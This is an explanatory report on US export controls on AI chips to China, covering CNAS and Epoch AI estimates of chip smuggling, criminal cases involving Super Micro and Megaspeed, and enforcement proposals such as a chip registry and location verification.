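# The Center for a New American Security on AI chip export controls and smuggling to China

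## The US chip controls and the CNAS researchers who study them

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, at first under a general presumption of refusal. The stated purpose is to slow China's military modernisation and its use of AI for surveillance. China still gets some of the computing power, both legally and illegally. Smugglers bring chips in through third countries, Chinese companies rent time on chips abroad, and chip designers sell versions just below the legal limits. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, have tried since 2023 to measure the smuggling and work out what the government could do about it.

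### AI chips and compute

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models in data centres. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, including the A100, the H100, the H200 and the Blackwell series. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers by passing huge amounts of data through it, and running the finished model is called inference. The processing capacity available for either is called compute. Since chips differ in power, researchers often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total processing power.

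No single chip can train a leading AI model in a useful amount of time, so developers split the work across many chips. These chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), the first of two working papers by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, estimated that a general-purpose model at the frontier of that time required thousands or even tens of thousands of chips. A lab could use fewer or older chips, but training would cost more and take longer. The debate is therefore about whether a lab can gather thousands of chips, since a handful would make little difference.

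Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, argues that advanced chips remain just as important despite more efficient software. By her account, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, which helps followers catch up, but each advance of the frontier still takes far more compute than the last. Her test case is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1. It performed about as well as o1 and used much less compute than comparable Western models. Egan responds that following a known path takes less compute than finding a new one, and she quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang had an interest in seeing the bans lifted, but a company that no longer needed the chips would hardly have complained. Egan also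 argues that a government can control chips far more easily than know-how, because chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain.

### The Bureau of Industry and Security

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. Its press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it as the legal basis. BIS keeps a list of goods that need a licence for certain destinations. In this report, a controlled chip is an AI chip powerful enough that exporting it to China requires such a licence. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions that exporters may not supply without a licence. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single exporter by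 writing to it, as it did for some AI chips in the months before October 2022.

A licence requirement covers both exports from the United States and re-exports, in which a US-controlled item is sent from one foreign country to another. Enforcement officials worry most about diversion, in which an exported chip goes to a user or country that its licence or the rules do not allow. Diversion often involves a front company, a firm that buys chips in its own name to hide the real buyer.

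To catch diversion, BIS sends officers to check that goods are where the buyer said they would be. These checks need the host government's cooperation. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS puts a company on a public "Unverified List" if the host government has stalled a check for 60 days, and a further 60-day process can move the company to the Entity List. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, point out that Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly keep BIS from investigating inside China. Exporters commit a crime only if they break the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil fines without proving that an exporter knew of a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. As a result, exporters have little legal reason to look closely at where their chips end up.

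### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first general limits on AI chips for China, with effect from 21 October 2022. BIS justified them by China's use of advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its citizens. (The same rule restricted the machinery for making advanced chips, which is a subject of its own.)

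A chip came under control only if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up the traffic in both directions over all its connections except those to volatile memory.
- It scored 4,800 or more when one multiplied its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation.

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying operations per second by bit length allows chips that do many low-precision calculations to be compared with chips that do fewer high-precision ones.

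The rule also covered chips that never enter the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, the licence requirement extends to a chip from any country if its maker used certain American technology or software, or made it in a plant whose major equipment derives from them, and if the seller knows the chip is going to China. Without this provision, the controls would have missed most of the chips they targeted, because Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan. BIS expected about 1,600 extra licence applications a year and said it would review most of them with a presumption of denial.

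The rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so a designer could keep selling to China by bringing a chip below one of them, and link speed was the easier one to give up. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia made versions of the A100 and H100, called the A800 and H800, with link speeds cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. For a year, Chinese buyers lost little except link speed. Slower links are a nuisance in a large cluster, but engineers can work around them, and DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

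### The October 2023 rule

BIS closed this gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023. The new rule dropped the link-speed condition altogether, which was enough to catch the A800 and the H800. It kept the old score under the name "total processing performance" and added a second measure, "performance density", which is the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. (Only silicon made with an advanced, non-planar transistor process counts towards the area.) The thresholds for data-centre chips are these:

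| Total processing performance | Performance density | Export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |

The notice procedure is not available to military users. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, are controlled only if they score 4,800 or more, and those chips qualify for the same notice procedure.

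The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* that the rules measure density because a limit on total performance alone would encourage buyers to combine many small chips to match one large one. A chip that scores 2,000 on 400 square millimetres of silicon, for example, has a density of 5, and its exporter has to notify BIS. If the designer spreads the same performance over 800 square millimetres, the density falls to 2.5 and the chip can be sold to China free of these controls, but it uses twice the silicon for the same work.

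The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to many countries from which BIS feared chips would be diverted to China, though BIS would presume approval for most of them. Sellers now also needed a licence to supply a controlled chip to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the firm's data centre was in another country. BIS wanted to stop such firms from setting up servers abroad to train their models.

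Chips below the thresholds stayed legal, and Nvidia again designed chips to fall just under them. It announced three new ones for China, of which the H20 became the most important. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a modified H100 with fewer processing cores but with fast, high-bandwidth memory. At a peak of about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the H20 scores roughly 2,370, with a density of about 2.9, just under every limit in the table. The rule limited arithmetic performance but not memory. A chip running a finished model spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory, so the H20 was good for inference despite being poor for training.

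Chinese companies also kept remote access, meaning they could rent chips in data centres elsewhere over the internet. A Chinese company could no longer freely own controlled chips in Malaysia, for example, but it could rent them from a non-Chinese owner. In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service still counted such third-party computing among the options open to China.

Both rules set fixed thresholds, while chips keep improving. In the 2023 CNAS paper, Fist and Grunewald estimated that performance per dollar doubles roughly every two years, so the gap between what China may buy and what everyone else may buy grows even if the rules don't change. The controls are meant to create this growing gap, but it also makes a smuggled chip worth more to its buyer each year.

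### Changes since 2023

The government has changed course several times since then:

- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with caps on the computing power that most countries could import. The Trump administration rescinded it in May.
- April 2025: The government required a licence for the H20, which stopped its sale to China.
- August 2025: BIS approved H20 sales to China on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.
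- January 2026: BIS allowed sales of the H200, a chip far above the 2023 thresholds.

### CNAS and its authors

CNAS publishes research on defence and foreign policy, and its Technology and National Security Program produced the work on chips. The organisation takes no institutional positions, so the views in each paper are its authors' own. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that also pays for research on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the 2025 smuggling paper and Egan's report of the same year. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control over its publications.

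Tim Fist is an engineer who spent five years working on AI chips and software before moving to policy. In June 2025 he was an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS and director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. His co-author Erich Grunewald, a former software engineer, was then a compute policy researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They wrote the two smuggling papers, and their proposals include location verification, a feature that lets a chip's owner prove roughly where the chip is by timing its replies to servers at known locations.

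Janet Egan was a director in the Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, where she worked on 5G security, foreign investment and supply chains. By July 2025 she was a senior fellow at CNAS. Her research extends beyond smuggling to who should have access to American compute and on what terms. She wants Washington to enforce its controls on China more strictly while offering friendly countries more access.

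*Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023), CNAS's early analysis of the controls, appeared in Foreign Policy in June, between the two rules. Fist wrote it with Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, and Jordan Schneider, who edits the newsletter ChinaTalk. They drew on press reports that blacklisted Chinese institutions, including the country's top nuclear weapons laboratory, had obtained restricted chips through smuggling and cloud rental. Small traders were bringing chips in through neighbouring countries, and according to one report, 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China. By itself, that figure is weak evidence of smuggling, since Chinese companies could buy the A100 lawfully until the autumn of 2022. But the essay identified both smuggling and cloud rental when the rule in force did little about either, and it concluded that BIS would have to "get more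 creative".

The CNAS authors and their critics have since disagreed on three questions. The first is how many controlled chips smugglers bring into China. Grunewald and Fist's own estimate for 2024 ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The second is whether BIS and the chip companies could stop most of that smuggling without placing intolerable burdens on lawful buyers and sellers. The third is whether the United States should withhold AI chips from China, sell it some of them, or rent it computing power in data centres that Americans control.

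## How many AI chips are smuggled into China

No one has counted the smuggled chips. BIS cannot investigate inside China and exporters seldom know where their chips end up, so every published total is an extrapolation from the cases that journalists and prosecutors have found. Those totals have risen from hundreds of chips for 2023 to several hundred thousand by the end of 2025. Smuggling has almost certainly grown, but researchers have also changed their models' inputs, and it is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from each.

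### The 2023 forecast

When Fist and Grunewald wrote the 2023 CNAS paper, they had little evidence beyond reports of small underground sales in Shenzhen and a video of someone who seemed to own four H100s. They guessed that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China that year, or plausibly the low thousands, mostly through independent traders.

The authors expected the trade to grow, because a rising share of the world's chips would exceed the fixed legal thresholds, creating more chances for diversion. They thought a concerted smuggling effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. The simulated outcomes ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, and the top of that range was about 4 per cent of all the AI chips expected to be made in 2025. In 2025, the authors summarised the forecast as a 50 per cent chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in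 2024. They had originally asked readers to treat the figures mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was plausible.

### The estimate for 2024

By June 2025, Grunewald and Fist believed that the concerted effort had begun. Their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, eleven times the midpoint of their earlier forecast. The new range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its low end is below the old midpoint, so the two papers do not contradict each other.

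The Center for a New American Security offers four lines of evidence of smuggling, and the first two concern motive more than quantity. First, Chinese traders have evaded American controls before. Shipments of US chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022, despite sanctions. Second, Chinese developers prefer American chips. Of 22 notable AI models developed wholly in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, and the best banned chip was about seven times as fast for training as the best one China could legally import. This evidence makes smuggling likely, but some of the other 20 models, such as DeepSeek's, were trained on chips their developers had bought legally.

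The third line of evidence is journalism, with six news outlets independently reporting large-scale smuggling. The Information reconstructed one deal in detail. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a front company there, with a website and an email address, and rented space in a data centre to house the chips in case Nvidia sent inspectors. Some weeks later the chips left for China. Another smuggler handled an order worth $103 million, and Singapore arrested three people suspected of misstating where $390 million of servers were going. Sellers described labelling their shipments as tea or toys. According to these reports, smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests they were not scarce. One Chinese start-up founder guessed that there were more than 100,000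 H100s in the country.

For the fourth line of evidence, the authors searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips: 57 for servers, which typically hold eight chips each, and 75 for single cards. A few sellers stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. If every listing had the average stock behind it, the total would be 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or roughly 98,000 chips. The listings are good evidence that a market exists, but they are a poor guide to its size. The authors call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, and several may advertise the same goods. On the other hand, large buyers would probably deal directly with suppliers and never appear on such sites.

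If the simulated range is right, smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the training compute that China acquired in 2024 (median 10 per cent) and between 1 and 30 per cent of its inference compute (median 6 per cent). The rest came from about a million H20s and Huawei's Ascend chips, whose numbers are also estimates. The paper predicted that the smuggled share would grow in 2025, because the United States had by then stopped H20 sales.

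### How the simulation works

The figure of 140,000 comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates a total for the year. The spread of the totals reflects the uncertainty in the inputs. Grunewald and Fist model two smuggling routes. In one, small traders use front companies to buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the other, a working cloud company in South or Southeast Asia buys chips in bulk from a server maker or chip company, keeps some and sends the rest to China.

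| Route | Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small traders | vendors selling into China | 38 | 150 |
| Small traders | chips per vendor per month | 17 | 1,000 |
| Cloud fronts | companies involved | 1 | 10 |
| Cloud fronts | chips bought per company per year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Cloud fronts | share diverted to China | 40% | 99% |

The vendor estimate starts from a July 2024 press report of about 70 sellers openly advertising controlled chips. Wall Street Journal reporters verified 25 of them. The Center's researchers found a similar number in their own search and assumed that the true number could be half or double that.

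The inputs for cloud fronts are based more on reasoning about what a careful smuggler would do. The authors counted roughly ten mid-sized providers in each of four countries and assumed that no more than a quarter were involved in smuggling. They reasoned that a front would keep its orders below 100,000 chips to stay out of the news. It would also have to run some of its chips, since a data centre that uses little power and has no customers looks suspicious.

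The Center for a New American Security estimates a 75 per cent chance that small traders were the only major route in 2024 and a 20 per cent chance that both routes operated. The remaining 5 per cent is the chance that the whole framework is wrong.

For ranges this wide, a sensible middle value is the geometric midpoint, the square root of the low value times the high value, because it is the same multiple away from each end. For the small traders, this gives about 75 vendors each selling about 130 chips a month, or about 118,000 chips a year. For the cloud fronts, it gives about 63,000 a year, but these operate in only a fifth of the simulated cases. The median of 140,000 therefore depends mostly on the small-trader estimate, especially the figure of 130 chips a month per vendor.

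The press reports give weak support for that number. By the paper's tally, they imply that a vendor sells an average of about 200 chips a year. The simulation uses this average as the bottom of its range, and the middle of the range is nearly eight times higher. At 200 chips each, 75 vendors would sell only 15,000 chips a year.

Grunewald and Fist defend the higher range by citing single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, monthly orders in the hundreds, and professional smugglers whom reporters may have missed. They concede that journalists are more likely to notice large orders than small ones. A total of 15,000 looks too low, since those three deals alone add up to 9,200 chips and reporters are unlikely to have found most of the trade. But the gap between 15,000 and 118,000 comes from Grunewald and Fist's judgement about unreported sales. They also say their method probably understates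 the difficulties of smuggling, because they concentrated on how it could succeed.

Grunewald and Fist are inconsistent about how sure they are. In one place they write that the evidence "strongly suggests that at least 100,000 AI chips were smuggled" in 2024, and in another that a total above 100,000 is "more likely than not". Only the weaker wording fits their model. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a later estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI chips, gives the CNAS model's 90 per cent interval as 20,000 to 800,000. If the distribution is lognormal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale), a median of 140,000 with that interval implies about a 60 per cent chance that the total exceeded 100,000.

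### Nvidia's denials

Nearly all the reported cases involve Nvidia's chips, and for years the company denied that there was a problem. It said that its partners must "strictly adhere to all export control restrictions" and that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". In May 2025, a month before the CNAS estimate appeared, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an interview that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*, 2025). He argued that the hardware was too big to smuggle easily, since a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes.

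The weight of a Grace Blackwell system has little bearing on the cases reported until then, which mostly involved H100s in eight-chip servers or as single cards. Singapore had also made its arrests four months earlier, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that no evidence exists, even though an arrest does not prove diversion.

### Epoch AI's count

Epoch AI added up the chips publicly alleged to have left legitimate supply chains or gone missing. By the end of 2025, the total was almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the compute that China had obtained through legal imports and domestic production.

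Epoch says the true number could be higher or lower than this figure. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but the figure also leaves out undiscovered cases. Two cases make up most of the count. Super Micro, an American server maker, accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, for about 111,000. The other cases total about 30,000, including 1,776 H100s handled by a company called Hao Global. According to a plea deal, those H100s are believed to have reached China.

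Epoch then estimated the total, including undiscovered cases, in two ways. The first adjusted the alleged cases for error and for the share of smuggling that comes to light. Guided by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch used a middle value of 25 per cent for that share, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplied the number of resellers in China by their sales, which gave 700,000. Combining the two produced a median of 660,000 smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China.

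For 2024, the resale estimate uses the CNAS range of 38 to 150 vendors and the same sales per vendor, so any error in those inputs carries over. Epoch's figure for that year, 169,000 chips, is close to the CNAS one, as expected from the shared inputs. The estimate from alleged cases does not depend on vendor numbers, but it needs a detection rate that no one has measured for chips.

Trade records have so far revealed far fewer smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders sent through Malaysia, Vietnam or India to Hong Kong or mainland China from 2023 to 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, which would buy fewer than 300 chips at the $50,000 per chip paid in the Malaysian deal. C4ADS also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought between July 2025 and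 January 2026. Outsiders can document little of the trade shipment by shipment, because searches like this miss servers that smugglers declare as other goods, such as tea. The low total is therefore only weak evidence against the larger estimates.

### The Super Micro indictment

The largest criminal case concerns Super Micro's servers. On 19 March 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against three people for conspiring to divert American AI technology to China, according to a document published by the Senate Banking Committee. One of them was a co-founder of Super Micro, who then left its board. According to Epoch's description of the indictment, prosecutors allege that the defendants directed $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that could neither store nor use so many and was sending them on to China.

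In the indictment, prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers went to China in April and May 2025. They also allege, without giving a figure, that most of the servers the front company ordered went there, and Epoch's model allows for anywhere from half to all of the $2.5 billion. At Epoch's rate of about 80,000 chips for $2.5 billion, the $510 million would be around 16,000 chips. If prosecutors prove only the $510 million allegation, one group moved more chips in two months than the low calculation above gives for all small traders in a year.

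Nvidia changed its tone after the charges. Shortly before a 2026 trade show in Taiwan, Huang publicly urged Super Micro to tighten its export compliance, according to Techstrong IT's *Nvidia CEO Huang urges Super Micro to tighten export compliance* (2026). Days earlier, Taiwanese prosecutors had begun the island's first formal crackdown on illicit exports of AI hardware.

### Megaspeed

The case against Megaspeed rests on about 50,000 Nvidia chips that are unaccounted for. Bloomberg reported that the company imported at least 136,000 chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's inspectors had catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch counts the difference as alleged diversion, but its model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. Data centres often leave new servers in their boxes for months, so such a gap can be innocent.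 If the missing chips did go to China, Megaspeed diverted about 37 per cent of its purchases, close to the 40 per cent minimum used for a cloud front in the CNAS simulation.

The two largest alleged schemes resemble that cloud-front route more than the small-trader route, because in each a single buyer allegedly acquired chips in bulk near the top of the supply chain. Grunewald and Fist gave this kind of bulk buying only a 20 per cent chance of being a major route in 2024. If the allegations are true, a model for 2025 would need to give it much more weight.

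Critics also allege that Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, in which case sellers would have needed a licence to supply it in any country. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, cites reporting that Megaspeed passed to a new Singaporean owner three weeks after the US tightened its rules in October 2023. Four days later it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers, had never run a data centre and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, became its main customer. Renting chips to Alibaba from outside China was generally legal until the rule of November 2026, and Epoch's estimates exclude such remote access.

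Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it operates from Singapore and follows all applicable rules, including American export controls, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Nvidia at first defended the company. Its spokesman said that employees who had just visited Megaspeed "found no evidence of diversion", according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, published in October 2025. He added that Megaspeed's owner was based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders.

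### Huang's testimony

Huang gave a different account to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as telling the committee's chairman, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025, the year he told Bloomberg there was no evidence of it.

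Jensen Huang attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer", far down the supply chain, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also revealed that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. He said Nvidia's staff "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in 2025, but McGuire notes that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

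In his written statement to the committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China. This is narrower than his claim in May 2025. It concerns what Nvidia believed when it sold the chips, so it could be true no matter how many of them ended up in China. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still looking into it. The Justice Department is also looking into it.

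Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he did not give a number. McGuire considers that number the most important thing the hearings could have established. He argues that to get it, investigators will have to go through the records of Nvidia and all its customers and work out how many chips each data centre in Southeast Asia received.

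## Whether enforcement can work, and what it would cost

Investigators need those records because BIS has not known where each exported chip was supposed to be. In the 2023 CNAS paper, Fist and Grunewald pointed out that BIS had no reliable way to tell, so it could not notice when a chip went missing. Most of their proposals since then are meant to solve this problem with little money and few staff.

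### A chip registry with random inspections

CNAS's main proposal in 2023 was a registry of exported AI chips. BIS would approve most exports by default, provided the seller reported the chips, and owners would report any later resale, loss or destruction. Every two weeks BIS would draw serial numbers at random and tell the owners to mail those chips to one of about 30 American commercial offices around the world. Staff there would check the serial number, look for signs of tampering and return the chip within a day or two. The deadline for sending in a chip would be too short for an owner to retrieve it from China unnoticed. An owner who failed to produce a chip could face an investigation, a visit or an order blocking further purchases.

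BIS would not have to find every smuggled chip this way. It would only have to inspect enough chips to learn whether anyone was smuggling on a large scale. The number of inspections is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

where

- S is the number of controlled chips abroad,
- N is the smallest number of smuggled chips that BIS wants to be able to detect,
- p is the confidence it wants, and
- n is the number of chips it must inspect.

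If N of the S chips are missing, a chip drawn at random is where it should be with probability 1 − N/S, and n such draws include no missing chips with probability (1 − N/S)ⁿ. BIS wants the second probability to be at most 1 − p, and solving for n gives the formula.

Fist and Grunewald put the stock abroad at 1 million chips and set N at 10,000, about enough for a large training cluster. For 90 per cent confidence, the sum is ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or 229 inspections. Repeating the exercise every six months takes about 460 a year, roughly one chip in 2,000. If 140,000 of the million were missing, as in the later median estimate for 2024, 16 inspections would be enough. The formula gives these results for other cases:

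| Controlled chips abroad | Smuggled chips | Inspections for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 140,000 | 16 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 229 |
| 1 million | 100 | about 23,000 |
| 10 million | 140,000 | 164 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | about 2,300 |

Smuggling on the scale that CNAS now estimates would therefore be very easy to detect if two assumptions hold. The first is that the smuggled chips are in the registry. Chips exported before the registry existed would be missing unless their owners declared them. If only half of the 140,000 smuggled chips were registered, BIS would need 32 inspections instead of 16. That is still very few, so smuggling would be easy to detect even if many of the chips were missing from the registry.

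The other assumption, that an owner cannot explain away a missing chip or fake its presence, matters more. The paper estimates that about 5 per cent of AI chips in heavy use fail each year. Out of a million chips, that is 50,000 failures, and a smuggler could hide 10,000 smuggled chips among them by reporting those chips as broken. BIS would have to ask for the dead chips as proof.

The failure rate also makes the proposal easier to carry out, since data centres already replace chips routinely. Inspections would add only about one swap for every hundred that failures cause.

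Fist and Grunewald estimated that the programme would cost $10–12 million a year, about 5 per cent of BIS's 2023 budget. Nearly all of this is fixed, with $9.9 million for 33 staff and about $0.9 million for equipment and replacement chips. Each inspection adds only $200. At 500 inspections a year, each one would cost about $22,000 in total, not far below the price of the chip, because the staff in most offices would have little to do. The programme could carry out 30,000 inspections a year, but would then cost nearly $17 million by the paper's figures. A pilot using BIS's existing inspectors would cost less than $1 million, which looks like much better value at the start.

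The paper made three other recommendations. BIS should require a licence or a report for very large orders, with approval presumed if the seller has screened the customer. Washington should help nine governments, mostly in Southeast Asia, run their own checks on buyers, since BIS carried out only about 1,000 checks worldwide in 2021. Congress should give BIS about $57 million more a year.

Four months later, CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), a formal response to the October 2023 rule, repeated the registry proposal. It also asked BIS to group countries by diversion risk and to say more clearly what the controls are for. It considered denying China the thousands of chips needed for the largest general-purpose models fairly feasible. But a specialised model for the military and surveillance uses that BIS also wants to prevent may need only tens or hundreds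 of chips, or even ordinary gaming cards. The table shows that random inspection is hopeless at that scale. The response added that no definition can fully separate data-centre chips from consumer ones.

### Due diligence by sellers

By 2025 Grunewald and Fist had less faith in manual inspections, because they thought smugglers could easily fool inspectors. They proposed six measures, starting with the companies that sell the chips. Nvidia spent $4.4 billion on sales and administration in its 2024 financial year, about 20 times BIS's entire budget. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, says some of its members already verify customers' addresses, forbid resale by contract and audit their distributors. Grunewald and Fist doubt these steps will reduce smuggling much, because most diversion probably happens after a distributor has sold the chips on. They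 want Nvidia to impose the same duties on every firm in its distribution network and to share its plans confidentially with BIS.

The cost would fall mainly on the sellers. Grunewald and Fist consider it bearable because demand in the United States is so strong that Nvidia could sell the chips there if it turned away a suspicious buyer in Asia.

These measures are still largely voluntary, and the Megaspeed affair suggests they work poorly. McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calls it at least a "massive compliance failure inside Nvidia". He suggests that after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, Megaspeed may have obtained chips from Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Sellers need no licence to supply Aivres because the controls do not cover Chinese firms inside the United States. Nvidia's refusal to sell to a customer achieves little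 if another Nvidia customer is free to supply it.

### Notification of large transfers

The second measure is a more limited version of the registry, which BIS could set up under its existing powers and budget. Anyone who moved or sold more than 100 controlled chips within three months, with a foreign location or company involved, would have to tell BIS by the end of the following month. The report would list each chip's serial number and the name and address of its new owner and site. Grunewald and Fist drafted the text and based it on an existing rule for thermal cameras.

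A smuggler would lie or not report, but either would itself be an offence, and the serial number of a chip later found in China would identify its last declared owner. Large sellers already hold this information, so the burden on them would be small.

The rule's weak point is its 100-chip threshold. Press reports imply that a typical vendor in China sells about 200 smuggled chips a year, or 50 a quarter, so the firms supplying such a vendor could stay under the threshold. The rule would be more effective against bulk buyers, who dominate the cases alleged since.

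The November 2026 export rule regulates some of the same trade more heavily by requiring licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. BIS learns from a licence application who the buyer is before the sale, but it would learn where the chips go next only if there were a duty to report later transfers.

### Location verification

Notification still depends on what owners declare. Location verification would let BIS or the chip designer check the declared location by timing a chip's reply to a server, because signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 500 km of the server.

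This is an upper limit, and the chip is usually much closer because cables take detours and equipment adds delay. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer, because no signal travels faster than light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, for example, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The time limit for replies has to be shorter near the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the border, so a 5-millisecond reply to a server there would not rule out southern China. The reply must also come from the chip itself, because if a smuggler could copy the secret key that identifies the chip, any computer in Malaysia could answer for it.

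A missing reply is much weaker evidence than a fast one, because the chip may be in China, or it may be broken, switched off, cut off from the internet for security or still in its box. But if several thousand chips sold to the same buyer fail to reply, BIS has good reason to send an inspector. Grunewald and Fist would therefore require owners to prove regularly that their chips are outside China, as a condition of importing them. The check would not stop a smuggled chip from working or catch a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, since those chips are where they should be.

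The costs look modest. Chip designers could add the feature through a software update and would need a set of servers outside China. Sellers would no longer need to make some of the inspections they now make in person. Grunewald and Fist mention other safeguards that could be built into chips, but they recommend this one because it uses established techniques. Fist had covered built-in safeguards in a December 2024 CNAS working paper with Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri.

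The Semiconductor Industry Association disagrees. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but its engineers seem to have been more confident in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said that the company's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster co-sponsors the bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

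Nvidia's later conduct supports him. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Given that software, it is hard for Nvidia to argue that tracking is infeasible. The requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed, but not a small trader who buys servers from a reseller.

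Another worry is that such a feature would let the designer or the government spy on users. Grunewald and Fist reply that timing a message reveals nothing about the data on the chip, and that under their design the owner decides when to run the check. But an owner who refused to run it would lose access to new chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill would have required location verification on controlled chips within six months and required exporters to report any chip that stopped confirming its location. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is weaker. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which can be location signals, on-site audits or, according to Newsroom America, statements from the companies themselves.

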